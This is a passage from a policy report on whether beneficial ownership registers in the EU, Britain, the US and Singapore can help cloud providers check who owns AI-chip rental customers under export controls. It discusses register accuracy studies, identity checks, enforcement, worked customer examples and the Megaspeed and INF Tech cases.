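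The wording also creates a problem for checks on existing customers. Article 12 refers to people who are likely to enter into a transaction, whereas the US remote-access rule requires providers to watch for later changes. A renewal or a large new order probably counts as a new transaction, but it's less clear whether a provider could look up an existing customer just because a year had passed.

A register can also refuse an applicant outside the EU, such as a provider in the United States or Singapore, if sending the data abroad would break EU data protection rules. An ordinary American cloud provider would not qualify under the category for foreign businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, because it has no such duties. An American provider with a European subsidiary could have the subsidiary apply, but passing the data on to the parent would raise the same data protection problem.

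The provider could not buy the data either. The directive gives firms that sell anti-money-laundering products access to the registers, but those firms may supply products containing the data only to obliged entities and authorities. A commercial database that a cloud provider can subscribe to would therefore have to get its ownership information elsewhere, for instance from a register that is still open to the public.

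### What an approved provider would see

Suppose customer C from the earlier example were a Dutch company with the same owners: its founder, F, and the holding company H, which belongs mainly to the listed company L and the investor P.

Under the EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, more of the people behind C would count as beneficial owners than under a method that multiplies the percentages. Transparency International EU sets out the rule for chains that combine ownership and control. H controls C because it owns more than half of it, so anyone who owns at least 25 percent of H is a beneficial owner of C. P therefore qualifies by owning 40 percent of H, although P's share of C is only 24 percent. Someone who owned half of L would also qualify, because L owns half of H and that person would indirectly own 25 percent of H.

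If nobody behind L meets the threshold, the provider would see F and P, with their nationalities and the extent of their interests, but not H or L.

The register may hold the missing information. Journalists, campaign groups and foreign anti-money-laundering authorities can see a description of the ownership or control structure, which could show that L is above H in the chain. The directive does not guarantee prospective business partners this description, so a reporter covering money laundering could learn more about C from the register than the company about to rent it thousands of chips could.

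The provider could also ask C to provide an extract from the register. Under the 2024 regulation, banks and other obliged entities will have to collect a recent extract or proof of registration from new corporate customers, so many companies should have one ready. An extract that the provider can authenticate is better evidence than a form C has filled in, because it shows what C has told the government, though that may be untrue.

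### What BORIS does and does not provide

The Beneficial Ownership Registers Interconnection System (BORIS) links the national registers through a central EU platform. It is meant to let authorized users find entries in other member states without learning each national system. Under Article 17 of the directive, the Commission can set common technical rules for searching, confirming users' identities and taking payments.

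BORIS links the national registers but leaves the data in them, and what users can see through it depends on the kind of access they have. A cloud provider with no right to look up a Luxembourg company directly does not gain that right by using BORIS. Approval in one country makes the next application easier, but the provider must still show its connection with each customer.

The link between registers doesn't fill gaps in the entries either. If Brightwater has named the lawyer as its owner, BORIS will show the lawyer. BORIS also can't retrieve records from the Cayman Islands when a company registered there is in the middle of an ownership chain.

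Some companies from outside the EU will also appear in the registers. According to Transparency International EU, a foreign company must register its beneficial owners in a member state if it starts a business relationship with an obliged entity there, buys real estate, wins a public contract, or buys certain expensive vehicles, boats or aircraft. Germany and Latvia already apply the requirement to business relationships, and the other member states have until July 2027.

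Renting servers doesn't trigger this duty, because a cloud provider is not an obliged entity. A Singaporean customer that opens a bank account in France would have to register there, but one that pays a French data center from a bank in Singapore might not appear in any EU register. The shell companies reporters have traced in the chip trade were mostly formed in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Cayman Islands. A provider that searches BORIS for such a company will find nothing unless the company has some other tie to the EU.

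## How accurate the registers are

A cloud provider that can see a register entry still has to decide whether to believe it. Most of the evidence on how accurate registers are comes from Britain, whose register anyone can search or download for free. Researchers there have found tens of thousands of entries that appear to break the rules and a few that are impossible. Most companies seem to have simple ownership and file something plausible, but nobody can tell from the register alone how many plausible entries are false.

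### How an entry comes to be wrong

The most basic cause of errors is that companies fill in their own entries. Until March 2024, Companies House, the British registrar, had to accept filings in good faith and had little power to question them. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Global Witness, an anti-corruption group that analyzed the register in 2018, found an owner with a date of birth in the future.

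Some companies never file, though a provider can at least see that an entry is missing. The *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), by BEIS, then the British business ministry, counted 226,445 companies with no current ownership information in July 2017, a year after filing began. Reminders and enforcement had cut the number to 25,133 by January 2019.

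Other entries were correct when filed but are now out of date. From July 2027, EU companies will have up to 28 days to report a change and must check their information at least once a year, according to Transparency International EU. If Anna Vale secretly bought Brightwater from an honest founder, the register could still show the founder as the owner for four weeks without anyone breaking the law. Many companies don't check their entries unless they have to; in a British survey of 500 companies in January 2019, 43 percent had not checked theirs since first filing it.

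Nominees cause a different problem, because the person in the entry exists and has agreed to be listed. *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, by Jofre and Knobel (2025), found one individual listed as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to an agent that forms companies to sell later. That is a legitimate business, and the agent owns each company until someone buys it. The entry becomes false if the agent's name stays on the register after the sale.

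An owner can also keep their stake just below the threshold. If five cousins hold 20 percent each, the company can truthfully report that nobody owns a quarter of it. The cousins would still count as beneficial owners if they had agreed to act together and so controlled the company, but outsiders rarely see such agreements. The Tax Justice Network, where Knobel works, wants companies to report anyone with even one share or vote. Critics say registers and banks would then have to verify more owners. The group replies that a company already has to trace every holding to find out whether anyone's direct and indirect stakes add up to 25 percent. This is a good answer about the work of finding owners, but registers and banks would still have to check the extra ones.

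Some ownership chains end in a foreign company. British law lets a company name another British company as its owner, because a reader can look that company up too. It can also name a company listed on certain stock exchanges, which have their own disclosure rules. The law doesn't let it name a private company in Panama, because a reader couldn't trace the ownership any further, but many companies do this anyway. Trusts can hide owners just as well. Britain has a separate register for foreign companies that own land, and the public sees only the trustee's name unless Companies House approves a request for more. By March 31, 2026, it had received 27 requests and approved eight, according to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026).

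EU rules require a company that finds no owner to enter a senior manager instead. Britain has no such rule, but about 280,000 people in its register are listed as having some other kind of influence or control but no shares or votes. Jofre and Knobel suspect that some of them are managers.

### Mistakes and lies

Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment can produce the same entry. One British company lists 41 owners, each with at least 25 percent of the votes. Its name suggests that residents set it up to manage their building, so they probably misunderstood the form. Software that added up the percentages would have caught the error.

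An entry that names a foreign company is harder to judge, because the owner may be hiding or the company's lawyer may not know the rule. A company secretary who commented on Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) described correcting such errors made by lawyers at big firms, and blamed Companies House's system for accepting the filings.

The best evidence on how common honest mistakes are comes from early 2018, when Companies House wrote to more than 3,000 companies that had named another company as their owner, in many cases perhaps wrongly. Over 70 percent updated their records, 5 percent confirmed that the entry was right, and Companies House was still pursuing the rest when BEIS reported. Many companies will therefore correct an entry when someone points out a problem, but a company that wanted to hide its owner could also have replied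 by giving a nominee's name.

Better forms and reminders are therefore worthwhile, but they mainly help people who want to comply. To catch Vale, the registrar would need evidence from a source other than Brightwater, such as bank records, Corran's shareholder agreement or a former employee.

### What researchers found in the British register

Four studies give most of the available numbers. Each looked for different problems, so their results don't add up to an overall error rate.

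| Study | Data | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness | Whole register, March 2018 | Searched for common ways of avoiding disclosure | 335,010 companies said they had no owner; 10,150 named a foreign company that was probably ineligible; 328 were in circular structures |
| BEIS | 500 companies, January 2019 | Asked each company how many owners it had and compared the answer with the register | 67 percent of the answers matched |
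| Jofre and Knobel | 6.1 million active entities, June 2024 | Looked for unusual ownership patterns | 20 percent named no individual owner |
| Tax Policy Associates | Whole register, March 2025 | Counted foreign companies named as owners, leaving out those it could match to a stock exchange | About 50,000 |

The BEIS survey is the only one of the four based on companies' own answers about their owners. The third of register entries that didn't match those answers may not all have been wrong. The counts typically differed by one owner, and BEIS pointed out that the person answering may have been wrong or that ownership may have changed recently. Some of the 67 percent that matched could also be wrong, because the survey compared the number of owners and not their names, and a company that had lied to the register could have repeated the lie to the interviewer.

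BEIS also reported that over 99 percent of companies complied with the duty to file. This figure and Jofre and Knobel's finding that a fifth of companies name no individual can both be true, because a company can comply by declaring that it has no owner. In January 2019, 12 percent of companies had either declared this or said they were still trying to identify an owner. Such statements are often legitimate, for instance when a company has five equal shareholders. Jofre and Knobel could not distinguish companies with legitimate statements from those that had broken the rules.

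The fivefold difference between the 2018 and 2025 counts of ineligible foreign owners may partly reflect their different methods. Global Witness counted only owners from countries without an eligible stock exchange, so it would have missed a private company in the United States. Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, included private companies from anywhere abroad. It first published a figure of 65,000, then cut it to 50,000 after finding that many of the companies included were probably compliant. Its map also shows dissolved companies and former owners, so the number of active companies with the problem may be lower still. The think tank still believes that the vast majority of the 50,000 entries were unlawful.

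Comparing many companies can reveal more than checking any one entry. Global Witness examined addresses shared by more than 100 companies. On average, 3 percent of the companies at such an address claimed to have no owner, but at some addresses 99 percent did. At a business center in Leeds, 95 percent of 1,157 companies claimed this, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 of them.

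Global Witness also checked three British companies at the center of a lawsuit over money allegedly taken from PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest commercial lender. In 2017 all three said they had reason to believe they had no owner to report. By March 2018, two of them had named the same Ukrainian man. The new entries may have been more accurate, or the man may have been a nominee, and a reader could not tell which from the register.

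Studies that look for anomalies can miss false information that looks ordinary. Jofre and Knobel warn that standard checks can miss a falsehood that people repeat consistently across several companies. If Brightwater and Corran were both British, for example, Brightwater could name Corran, Corran could name the lawyer, and both companies could give their banks the same answers. Researchers would not flag this structure because nothing about it would be unusual.

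The British government does not seem to have a direct measure of accuracy either. When a member of the House of Lords asked about accuracy in early 2026, the minister said the government tracks how many companies have filed their annual statement, how many people have verified their identity, and how many companies' records the registrar has corrected or removed. The answer, in the Department for Business and Trade's *Companies House* (2026), adds that further measures are in development. The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes a study, still under way in August 2026, of whether the reforms are making the register more reliable.

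### How far the British results apply elsewhere

FinCEN required companies to certify that their reports were true and to attach an image of each owner's identity document. These requirements made it harder to invent an owner, but no harder to name a nominee. When FinCEN wrote its access rule in 2023, it was still considering how to verify what companies reported.

The figures GAO obtained on the US registry count reports and searches, so they don't show how many reports were accurate. Outsiders cannot repeat the British studies on the US registry because it is closed to the public, and banks have never been able to compare its entries with their own files. If FinCEN goes ahead and deletes most of the reports, nobody will be able to check them. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reports that in June the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,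 urged the United States to make accurate and up-to-date ownership information available.

EU registers vary more. Before the 2024 reforms, they relied mainly on what companies and obliged entities reported, and verification standards differed between countries, according to Accountancy Europe's *6th Anti-Money Laundering Directive* (2026). The 2022 ruling that ended general public access also made them harder to study, since someone who can look up only one company at a time cannot search for patterns. The British error counts are therefore a poor guide to how many entries are wrong in, say, Luxembourg. The causes of error are probably more similar across countries, because nominees and outdated entries are a problem for every register that relies on what companies report about themselves.

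### What identity checks have achieved

Britain made identity verification compulsory for company directors and owners on November 18, 2025. They verify through a government website or an authorized agent, such as an accountant, and receive a personal code that they link to each company where they have a role. New directors must verify before they take office, but new owners have 14 days after joining the register, so a new company can trade for two weeks with an unverified owner.

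A year later, more than 12 million appointments were linked to a verified person, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). By November 11, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). Another 11.4 percent had not yet complied but were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

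These figures may reflect directors more than owners, because a company confirms in its annual statement that its directors have verified their identities, while owners link their codes separately. Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that 183,000 owners were in default in May 2026, when many others had not yet reached their deadline.

The requirement made companies look at their entries. In the two weeks after it began, Companies House accepted 18,200 changes to owners' details, 96 percent more than in the same period a year earlier. Applications to close companies rose by 24 percent over the following months. Some of these companies may have had invented owners who could not pass the check, although others were probably just no longer needed. Companies House also credits verification with more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and the discovery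 of 14,000 wrong addresses for owners. Those corrections make people easier to identify and find, but they don't show whether the people listed are the real owners.

Identity verification proves that the lawyer in Brightwater's entry is a real person and that nobody has impersonated him but, like a bank's passport check, it doesn't prove that he owns Brightwater.

The check still makes concealment harder. Vale can no longer use a stolen identity, so she needs a real person willing to make a false statement in their own name and risk prosecution. Because that person uses the same code for every company, Companies House can also connect the companies more reliably than it could by comparing names and birth dates. A nominee behind hundreds of companies should therefore be easier to spot, although one behind a single company would not stand out.

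The system also depends on the agents who do some of the checking. By the end of March 2026, they had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total. Companies House had suspended 74 agents and ended the registration of 56. In a separate investigation, Tax Policy Associates alleged that one business group had failed to disclose the owners of 27 companies with help from what appeared to be a "rogue" verification agent.

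The verification system does not yet cover limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, or the officers of companies listed as owners, and Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no date for including them. If a cloud customer's entry names another company as its owner, the provider therefore cannot tell from a "verified" label on the customer's directors who is behind that owner.

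### Powers to question, correct and inspect

Companies House can now demand an explanation of a suspicious filing, remove false information and add warnings to an entry. In the year to March 2026, it used its new powers on about 158,000 companies. By then it had removed 95,200 addresses given for owners and 151,000 registered office addresses. Addresses are easier to challenge than ownership because the person who lives at an address has a reason to complain when a stranger's company uses it.

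After an investigation, the High Court shut down three connected firms that had helped register more than 11,000 British companies for overseas clients, mainly in China. The firms carried out no anti-money-laundering checks and created a false impression that the clients ran real British businesses. Thousands of the companies had no genuine presence in Britain. There is no sign that any of them rented AI chips, and many may have had nothing to do with serious crime. But the case is particularly relevant to export controls because it shows that a British company number and address are weak evidence of where a customer is really based.

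The government also plans to make it harder to name an ineligible foreign company. A minister said in 2025 that a British company owned by a listed company would have to state which market lists it, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Companies* (2025). This should prevent many honest mistakes and give the registrar a detail to check against a public source, which is rare in ownership reporting.

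EU registers are due to get stronger powers by July 2027. Accountancy Europe explains that they will have to verify entries and check them against EU sanctions lists. They will be able to demand documents such as board minutes and partnership agreements, inspect a company's premises, either directly or through another authority, and fine companies that repeatedly fail to provide accurate information.

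These powers could expose a fake office or a shareholder list that contradicts the entry. They are less likely to uncover Vale, because the only copy of his agreement with the lawyer may be in his desk drawer. An inspector who visited Brightwater would find a mailbox. The register could ask its counterpart in Corran's home country for information, but the counterpart might hold only the lawyer's name, or refuse. What the powers uncover will depend largely on how many inspectors governments hire and which companies they visit. The Commission's recommendations on how to verify entries aren't due until July 2028, a year after the powers apply.

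### Reports from banks and other users

Discrepancy reports give a register information from businesses that have examined a company for their own reasons. When a bank in the EU finds that an entry differs from what it knows about a customer, it normally has to tell the register. In some cases it instead asks the customer to correct the entry within 14 days. Under the new rules, the register must take action to resolve a report within 30 working days. In the meantime, users see a warning on the entry. This warning is one of the more useful things an entry can contain for a cloud provider, because it shows that someone with access to the customer's documents disagreed with the entry.

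Discrepancy reports should work well for catching outdated entries, because a company that has changed hands often gives its bank the new owner's name but forgets to update the register. But if a company gives the same false name to both, as Brightwater might by naming the lawyer, the bank has no discrepancy to report unless it investigates further.

The 30-day deadline covers reports from obliged entities and authorities. A cloud provider is neither, so the deadline would not apply if it reported that a customer's entry looked wrong.

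Britain also lets ordinary users report errors, but few did in the register's early years. From April 2017 to December 2018, people viewed the register's pages on owners about 484,000 times a month. BEIS found that the online reporting tool received an average of ten queries a month about owners. Most visitors presumably did not already know who owned the company, so they could not have noticed an error.

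### Penalties

British courts have punished companies mainly for failing to file. By March 2019, they had convicted 65 directors and 77 companies of not telling Companies House who owned the companies. Typical fines were £300 to £500, and the highest was £1,000. Prosecutions fell from 43 in 2016 to none in 2022, and there were four in the first quarter of 2023, according to figures that Tax Policy Associates obtained.

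The first convictions for breaking the identity verification rules came in September 2026. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes fines of £80 to £307, plus costs, for three directors. Two had carried on as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had let one of them do so. The case did not involve false claims about ownership.

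Fines this small may prompt a forgetful director to file, and the fall in missing entries between 2017 and 2019 suggests that enforcement can get companies to comply. The fines would do little to deter a group that wanted to rent millions of dollars' worth of computing power. The law allows up to two years in prison for deliberately filing false information, but a prosecutor first has to prove who the real owner is, and British authorities have trouble reaching directors who live abroad.

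Britain has tried a different kind of penalty for foreign companies that own land. A company that doesn't register its owners cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against its property. About 33,100 companies had registered by March 2026. Companies House had also issued 445 fines, worth £23 million in total, for failing to register, although it later reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of them. Blocking a sale is probably a stronger incentive than a fine of a few hundred pounds, but a company may be able to avoid the restriction by registering a nominee instead of its real owner.

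### Does public access make a register more accurate?

Campaigners argue that open registers become more accurate because many more people can find errors. Britain's experience partly supports this. Global Witness says it could not have found the suspicious patterns without downloading the whole register, and BEIS confirms that Companies House responded by developing algorithms to look for them. Companies House also replaced some free-text boxes with menus after people filed misspelled nationalities and countries. The staff of a closed register could make the same improvements, but they would have to notice the problems themselves.

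Global Witness also argues that openness deters abuse. Its main example is the Scottish limited partnership, which money launderers had often used. These partnerships had to start naming their owners in June 2017, and by the end of that year new registrations were 80 percent below their late 2015 peak. The rule may have contributed to the fall, but registrations peaked well before it took effect, and journalists were exposing the partnerships during the same period. Some criminals may also have switched to another kind of company.

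Errors can also persist after outsiders find them. In 2018 Global Witness reported 328 companies in circular structures, where a group of companies appear to own one another and no human owns any of them. In 2019 it reported 487. In 2025 Tax Policy Associates could still map tens of thousands of ineligible foreign owners. For most of that time, Companies House lacked the power to reject a doubtful filing, so outsiders could point out problems faster than it could deal with them. The register was open throughout, but the more recent removals and corrections came after Parliament gave Companies House stronger powers.

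Public access therefore seems most valuable when the registrar can act on what outsiders find. It helps little against a lie that looks ordinary, because an outsider who reads Brightwater's entry has no more reason than the registrar to doubt the lawyer.

An open register also lets a cloud provider check more for itself. With a British customer, it can look for other companies at the same address and see whether the customer replaced its owner shortly before applying. A business partner who gets one company's basic details from an EU register sees a name and the size of a stake, but has no comparable way to find out that the same person is listed as the owner of many other companies.

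## Checking a corporate cloud customer, step by step

To check a corporate customer, a provider has to identify the chain of owners behind the company named on the order form. Four invented customers show where this works and where it fails. Each is honest and wants to rent a large number of AI chips from a provider with a data center in Malaysia.

- The Delaware customer is an LLC with a single owner, who lives abroad.
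- The German customer belongs to a Dutch holding company, which belongs to a Japanese company with shares listed in Tokyo. Nobody holds 25 percent of the Japanese company.
- The British customer belongs to a second British company, which two sisters own equally.
- The Singaporean customer belongs to a Hong Kong company, which belongs to a company in Shanghai.

The check has eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
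|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the legal entity | The order, a registration number and proof that the applicant acts for the company | One exact company |
| 2. Find its home register | The country or state where it formed | The offices that hold its records |
| 3. Establish a right to query | The provider's reason for asking | Access or a refusal |
| 4. Read the entry | The entry and its date | People's names, and perhaps the size of their stakes |
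| 5. Trace corporate owners | The name and home country of each company in the chain | A chart that ends in a person, a listed company, a government or a dead end |
| 6. Compare | The chart and the customer's own declaration | A match or a list of differences |
| 7. Decide | The differences, and the legal test that applies | Approval, limited use, refusal or a license application |
| 8. Repeat | News of changes, and a date for the next review | An updated chart |

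### Identifying the company

An order often gives a brand or group name, which can cover many companies. DayOne, a data center landlord, rented 18 megawatts of capacity to a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean computing company that Alibaba reportedly used. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, counted seven Megaspeed subsidiaries in five foreign markets. A landlord searching by name could have found an accurate record of the wrong subsidiary, a mistake that a registration number prevents.

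The provider also has to confirm that the applicant acts for the company. Anyone can copy a respectable company's name and registration number from a public register, so the provider should reach the company using contact details it has found independently.

If a customer resells computing power, a provider could trace the customer's owners perfectly and still not know who uses the chips. Many of the newer cloud companies in Southeast Asia give Chinese customers remote access to chips, and BIS makes clear that the November 2026 rule covers indirect as well as direct access. The provider would have to ask the reseller for the same information about the reseller's large customers.

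### Finding the register and getting access

A company's home register is in the place where the company was formed, which may be far from its office. Ownership records may also be split between two registers. Germany keeps shareholder lists in its commercial register and beneficial ownership records in a separate transparency register, while Companies House holds both for British companies.

The British check is the easiest, because anyone can read the entry for free within minutes. To check the German customer, the provider has to apply to the transparency register and give a reason connected with money laundering or a related crime. Only public authorities can see Singapore's central register of the people and companies that control local firms, but anyone can buy a company profile that lists the shareholders.

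The Delaware customer has no entry to request. It is exempt from reporting to FinCEN, and the provider could not search FinCEN's registry anyway.

The Delaware customer has no entry because of the law, and a refusal from the German register would also result from the law. Any similar company would get the same result, so neither is evidence against the customer. But the provider still has to get the ownership information from another source.

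### Reading the entry and following the chain

The British customer's entry lists the second British company as its owner, and that company's entry lists the two sisters. Companies House publishes ownership in bands, so each sister appears as holding "more than 25% but not more than 50%". This is precise enough for a 25 percent test but not for OFAC's sanctions rule, because a sanctioned person's stake alone would block the company at exactly 50 percent but not at 26 percent, and both figures fall in the same band. The shareholder lists that British companies file separately give exact holdings.

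If the provider gets access to the German customer's entry, it will probably find the names of the managing directors, because nobody holds enough of the Japanese parent to count as a beneficial owner. The provider learns more from the commercial register, which is free and names the Dutch holding company as the shareholder. The Dutch trade register records a company's shareholder when there is only one, and this leads the provider to the Japanese parent. The parent's annual report gives its headquarters, so the provider can answer the headquarters question without the beneficial ownership entry.

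For the Singaporean customer, the company profile lists the Hong Kong shareholder. Hong Kong companies list their own shareholders in annual returns that the public can buy, and a provider can use these to trace the ownership to Shanghai. Stopping at the Hong Kong company would be a mistake, even though Morrison Foerster note that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. The rule depends on the ultimate parent, and a Hong Kong holding company can belong to a British or American group.

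If the Hong Kong company were a Cayman Islands company instead, the provider would have to ask the customer who that company's shareholders were, because the public cannot look them up.

Each new country adds another register, often in another language. The records may also date from different times. If the Singaporean profile is from this week and the Hong Kong return is 11 months old, the provider can combine them into a chart of an ownership structure that never existed.

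How much of a customer's ownership the provider has to trace depends on the legal test. For the headquarters test, the provider can follow whoever controls each company to the top of the ownership chain. For the sanctions test, it also has to add up the stakes of minority owners.

### Comparing, deciding and checking again

The provider should ask for the customer's own ownership chart before revealing what it has found. Otherwise a dishonest customer could copy the provider's version.

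Many differences between the customer's list of owners and the register will be innocent. A customer may have changed hands last week, or may list a 20 percent owner whom the register does not require it to report. Names also vary, especially across alphabets. Press reports call Megaspeed's former managing director both Alice Huang and Huang Le. The provider should ask for an explanation and keep a record of the answer. It should be more concerned if the answer keeps changing or a stake remains unexplained.

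| Customer | Beneficial ownership register | Other company records | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | No entry | Little beyond the company's existence and its agent | Ask for ownership documents before allowing heavy use |
| German | Probably the managing directors | The Dutch holding company and the Japanese parent | Accept |
| British | The second company, then the sisters | Exact shareholdings | Accept after confirming where the second company is run |
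| Singaporean | Closed to the provider | The Hong Kong company and the Shanghai parent | Treat as Chinese and count its use toward the license threshold |

The provider could still accept the Singaporean customer, either by keeping its total for customers from the listed countries below the November rule's threshold or by applying for a license to exceed it.

The British customer needs one more check because a registered office can be just a mailing address. If the sisters run the second company from Macau, its British address does not establish where its headquarters are.

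The decision about the Delaware customer depends almost entirely on what the customer supplies. If the owner had given a friend's name and passport instead, none of the first six steps would have detected the false identity.

Ownership can change soon after a provider approves an account. Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023, in March and November. Thairath reports that the company became an official Nvidia partner four days after the second change, so an ownership check from October would already have been out of date by then.

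Companies House emails anyone who follows a company when that company files something new. Many registers have no such service, so a provider's contract should require customers to report changes of ownership. The provider should also check ownership again when a customer renews, places a much larger order or starts paying from a different company's account. It shouldn't assume the customer's bank has checked recently, since FinCEN has already relaxed the rules on repeat checks. FinCEN's November proposal would also change how often banks collect owners' details, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

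### What public records showed about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a useful example because reporters have already done much of this check. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) used records from Singapore's company registrar to show that another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, held all 10 million of Megaspeed's shares. Tan Yong Pong was the sole director of both companies, and according to Thairath, he also owned Swiftdata.

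A beneficial ownership entry would therefore very likely have named a Singaporean man and nobody in China. A provider relying on that entry would have found a local owner and a local parent company, and the customer's declaration would probably have matched it.

Visits to the addresses revealed more. The unit that Swiftdata gave as its registered address contained an interior design firm. Its co-founder said that the firm had been there for more than four years and that they did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. When The Straits Times had earlier visited the director's listed home, a relative said he did not live there and was believed to be based in China. It is odd for the parent of one of the region's largest chip buyers to have no visible office, and a provider could have found this out in an afternoon. None of this proves, however, that the director holds the shares for someone else.

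Megaspeed's Chinese origins were already public. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) traces the company to 2015, when it was called 7Road International, after the Chinese gaming group that then owned it. An October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road and described 7Road as a Chinese government-owned cloud company. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, cited Megaspeed's ownership claims as one of "many red flags". A provider that checked only current owners could have missed this history, though the company's filings included its former name.

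Megaspeed's finances suggested a link to Alibaba. Its liabilities rose from $22.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, nearly as much as its total assets, so other people's money had paid for almost everything it owned. A person familiar with the matter said that Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity. Corporate filings showed that Apex held a security interest in Speedmatrix, which gave Apex a claim on Speedmatrix's assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations.

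A beneficial ownership register does not normally list a company's lenders or the customers that have paid it in advance. A customer that has prepaid may have a lot of influence over the company, but the prepayment does not prove control. AsiaOne's source said such prepayments are common in the industry.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and Megaspeed's Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. It cited a significant risk that Megaspeed and Apex would divert advanced chips, a separate question from who owns the companies. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, and Megaspeed said its business was lawful. Nobody had found Megaspeed in violation of the export rules.

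DayOne told its lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix. By then, a name search would have been enough. A name search might still miss Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Indonesia and Australia, which do not appear to be on the list. The suspended affiliates rule would have covered them automatically.

### INF Tech did not hide

INF Tech, the start-up that used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, was openly based in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that it was not on the Entity List. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought the servers for about $100 million after securing INF Tech as a customer. A beneficial ownership register would have added nothing to what Indosat already knew.

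The seller had a less obvious Chinese connection. PC Gamer, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Indosat bought the servers from Aivres, a Silicon Valley manufacturer. The Chinese company Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent. A register that lists only people would not have included Inspur, and its one-third stake was below the 50 percent threshold that the affiliates rule later used.

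US export controls did not bar such rentals at the time, although the new rule contains claims about the legality of some earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute. A similar deal would now need a license. Even if each Blackwell chip counted only as much as an older H100, 2,300 of them would total about 36 million units, three times the threshold.

In both cases, a provider would have learned little from a beneficial ownership entry that it could not have learned more easily elsewhere. But reporters uncovered both cases, and they would be much less likely to uncover a front with a real office, a plausible local owner and no Chinese past. The two cases therefore cannot show how common such fronts are or what would expose them.

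### How much a match proves

Suppose that 1 percent of customers conceal their real owner, and that the register agrees with the customer's declaration for 90 percent of honest customers and 80 percent of concealers. The rate for concealers is high because most of them have told the register and the provider the same lie. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Among 10,000 customers, they give the following results.

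| | Register matches | Register differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Concealers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All customers | 8,990 | 1,010 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,990 customers whose declarations match, 80 are concealers, so a match lowers the chance of concealment only from 1 percent to 0.89 percent. A mismatch raises it to 20 in 1,010, or about 2 percent. A provider that rejected every mismatch would turn away 990 honest customers to stop 20 concealers, and would still accept the other 80.

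A match is reassuring only if honest customers match more often than concealers do. In the next table, 1 percent of customers are still concealers, but the other assumptions change.

| Honest customers who match | Concealers who match | Chance of concealment after a match | Chance of concealment after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.89% | 2.0% |
| 67% | 80% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.81% | 17% |
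| 90% | 20% | 0.22% | 7.5% |

In the second row, a match makes concealment slightly more likely. This happens when honest companies are careless about their entries while companies concealing their owners take care to keep their information consistent. The 67 percent comes from the British ministry's 2019 survey and is a rough guide at best, but it still shows why a provider shouldn't treat a perfect match as evidence that a customer is honest.

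In the third row, honest companies make far fewer errors. A mismatch then becomes a serious warning, but a match is hardly more reassuring than before, because concealers can still give the same false information to the register and the provider. Providers can get some of this benefit themselves by ignoring misspellings and recent sales and counting only differences that the customer cannot explain.

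A match is much more informative in the fourth row, where only 20 percent of concealers get through. To reach that rate, the provider would need evidence that the customer did not write, such as the source of its money or an inspection of its office. Checking three databases that all copy the same register would leave the provider in the first row.

### What fills the gaps

State company filings are the obvious alternative for checking the Delaware customer, but GAO found that the managers they name may not be the owners. Delaware asks for even less when an LLC forms. The certificate has to give little more than the company's name and its registered agent, who receives legal papers for it. GAO's *Minimal Ownership Information Is Collected and Available* (2006) found that only four states asked for some information on an LLC's owners when it formed, and that no state verified the identities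 of company officials. The agents who submitted the paperwork generally did not know who the owners were either.

State filings are still worth checking because they can confirm that a company exists and show when it formed. A two-week-old Delaware LLC that wants thousands of chips deserves more questions than one that has been in business for ten years.

Securities filings are much better for subsidiaries of listed groups. Companies that report to the US securities regulator name their significant subsidiaries each year, and investors generally have to disclose stakes above 5 percent. Auditors check the group's accounts, and a parent that misleads investors can be sued, so it has strong reasons to get the information right. But a group can leave small subsidiaries off the list, and a shell company used for a single rental contract may be one of them. These filings don't help with private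 owners such as the two sisters.

The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that companies use mainly in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation publishes the data for free. A full record gives a company's headquarters and the direct and ultimate parents that include it in their consolidated accounts. The headquarters test requires almost exactly this information, and a provider could find the German customer's Japanese parent in one search.

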